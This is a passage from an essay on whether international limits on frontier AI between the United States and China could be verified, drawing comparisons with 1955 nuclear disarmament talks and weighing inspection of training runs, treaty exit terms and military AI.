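This concern can be sincere. Daley explains that an inspector checking the size of a training run might learn how quickly a country can assemble chips, or how a company organises its most valuable work. AI could later extract more from this information than anyone expected when they shared it. Better monitoring can therefore make a government less willing to accept it. Inspectors with less access are less certain of what they find, so the other side asks for more access. Daley suggests designing monitoring systems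 that reveal only whether a country is complying, but he doubts that anyone can yet do this reliably against a hostile state.

### Cheating, detection and leaving the treaty

In his example, each side would have to declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring, but could otherwise continue as before. He thinks such a deal is possible when neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. But inspectors would have to discover an undeclared run within the weeks or months that training takes, because it is too late once the run has finished and someone has copied the model.

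Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that a treaty limiting frontier AI run for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. Moscow and the West had a similar argument in 1955 over whether each stage of disarmament should start on a fixed date.

It is easy to verify that a date has passed, but that does not show whether advanced AI has become safe. Finke therefore ranks accuracy above ease of verification when choosing these conditions.

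He would also let countries leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because the fastest large AI data centre so far took about that long to build. His main worry is a country outside the treaty that suddenly gets enough chips to compete. A quick exit could also make governments more willing to tolerate imperfect inspection, since a country that discovered cheating could respond sooner. But it would make the treaty less valuable to everyone who stayed.

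### Weapons and human control

Inspectors would find it much harder to check a limit on military AI. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules for AI weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of work.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) contrast AI with the missiles covered by a 1987 treaty. The treaty banned only one of two types of Soviet missile that looked the same from the outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement can show how an AI system will behave in a war. Researchers are trying to understand what happens inside AI models, but their methods cannot yet provide evidence that experts would generally accept.

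Governments also have reason to doubt that they could verify the understanding that Bessent described. An inspector could watch an officer approve a target on a screen, but could not tell whether the officer had really considered it, or rule out a software update that removed the approval step once a war began. The two governments might still make such a promise, since both have their own reasons not to let a machine start a war.

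Britain's broader goal of human control is hard to verify even if the developer cooperates fully. On 29 November the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham that there were "no known methods" to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the letter. If developers cannot ensure this for their own models, foreign inspectors cannot certify it. Inspectors could still check whether a company had tested a model, reported incidents and kept a working way to shut it down.

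### Applying the six signs

The doubt about training runs looks genuine by the two signs that are easiest to check, when it was raised and who raised it. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024, well before the 2026 summits, that most verification methods would need years of research. They hoped for ambitious international limits on AI, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty. Baker, Harack and their colleagues also want verification to work, and they agree that the technical tools are not ready.

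But these researchers also expect that governments could solve most of the problems for large data centres. A politician who cites them only to say that AI limits cannot be verified leaves out that part of their conclusion. Supporters of a slowdown have a reason to err the other way, by understating how much secrecy governments would lose or how easily a state could hide chips it bought before the treaty.

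In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that admitting independent evaluators with the same access as employees was the key step in making any slowdown verifiable, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. By November the company had begun working with such evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). This counts in his favour because it tests a form of inspection on his own company, but it does not show whether Anthropic would admit inspectors chosen by China.

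He also has reasons for opposing a pause that do not depend on verification. In the November essay he called stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. A verified freeze that included China would make that reason much weaker, but he would still believe that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely, and Anthropic would still have a commercial interest in selling it. His December statement suggests that verification could be decisive for him, but nobody will know unless China offers a freeze that inspectors can check.

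The AI companies have also supported research into verification, at least in words. On 28 July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down. According to Choussat and Khoja, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed this request. But an endorsement is a much smaller commitment than a research programme such as Project Vela. The extra £500 million that Burnham's government has announced covers testing AI models, cyber defence and protecting public services, with no mention of inspecting other countries.

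For the two governments, most of the signs are still inconclusive. The incident channel is a useful narrower agreement that avoids the verification problem, but neither side has publicly described the inspection it would accept for a larger one. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting.

That suggests a dispute that inspectors cannot settle. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. Goldstein suspects that China's interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to reduce the American lead. If either is right, better verification would not be enough to produce a treaty. Wagman (2026) is more hopeful, arguing in *The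 U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could work without trust. But both sides would still have to prefer the deal to continuing the race.

### What a sincere objector would do next

A government that sincerely doubts AI verification can say how much error it would accept. For example, it might ask for a 90 percent chance of detecting an undeclared run of more than 10²⁶ calculations before the run ends. Engineers could then work out how many chips inspectors could lose track of while still meeting that standard, and the other side could decide whether to allow the necessary access. If the government demands certainty instead, engineers have no error rate to work from, and the other side cannot tell how much access would be enough.

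The government can also pay for the missing tools. Baker and colleagues list several, including network devices that both sides can examine, tamper-proof cases for servers, and small computer clusters that both sides trust. They recommend pilot programmes and tests in which experts try to defeat each system. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one type of secure monitoring device in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

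The two countries could also test inspection on a small scale. Each might open one data centre and try to hide a training run there while the other side's inspectors looked for it. The American Joint Chiefs proposed a similar trial for military bases in October 1955. Daley recommends agreeing in advance on what the side hiding the run is allowed to do, and having independent experts repeat the tests. The tests should also measure how many secrets the inspectors learn, since fear of exposing secrets is often the real reason for refusing access.

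Daley cites as a precedent an international group of scientists who spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the system for verifying the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty. He thinks the rounds of testing for AI would need to be much shorter. Such testing would also make it harder for opponents to invent a new technical objection whenever an agreement was close.

Research is unlikely to remove doubts about hidden copies of existing models. A government that has these doubts but wants an agreement should therefore seek limits on future training or large-scale use, rather than proof that every copy is gone. If it keeps insisting on complete elimination, as the Defense Department did in early 1955 with its plan to control all atomic material, it is choosing terms that it knows will give it a reason to refuse a treaty.

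### Where the comparison with 1955 fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear weapons. Critics of the comparison object that AI is a general technology with many civilian uses, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the research. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison can still be useful, partly because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

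In 1955 governments owned the bombs and the plants that made them, so they could decide what inspectors saw. AI laboratories are privately owned, so a government today would first have to make its own companies open them, and the companies would have their own reasons to call inspection impossible. However, the companies' employees change jobs and publish research, which makes a large project harder to keep secret than it was at Hanford.

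Cheating on AI limits is easier to disguise because AI chips also have civilian uses. In 1955 a reactor making plutonium for bombs had few innocent explanations, but a data centre full of AI chips may be serving a bank. Inspectors therefore have to examine what the chips are computing, which exposes more commercial and military secrets than counting buildings would.

The biggest difference is speed. The accounting gap for bomb material took several years to become serious, and by 1955 the United States had known about it for at least five years. Finke estimates that American AI models are only about seven months ahead of China's, while Harack and colleagues think reliable checks on data centres would take five years of serious work to develop. A government could start that work today in good faith and still not have the tools when it needs them. But if it keeps citing the lack of tools and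 never funds their development, its doubts will remain valid largely because of its own choice.
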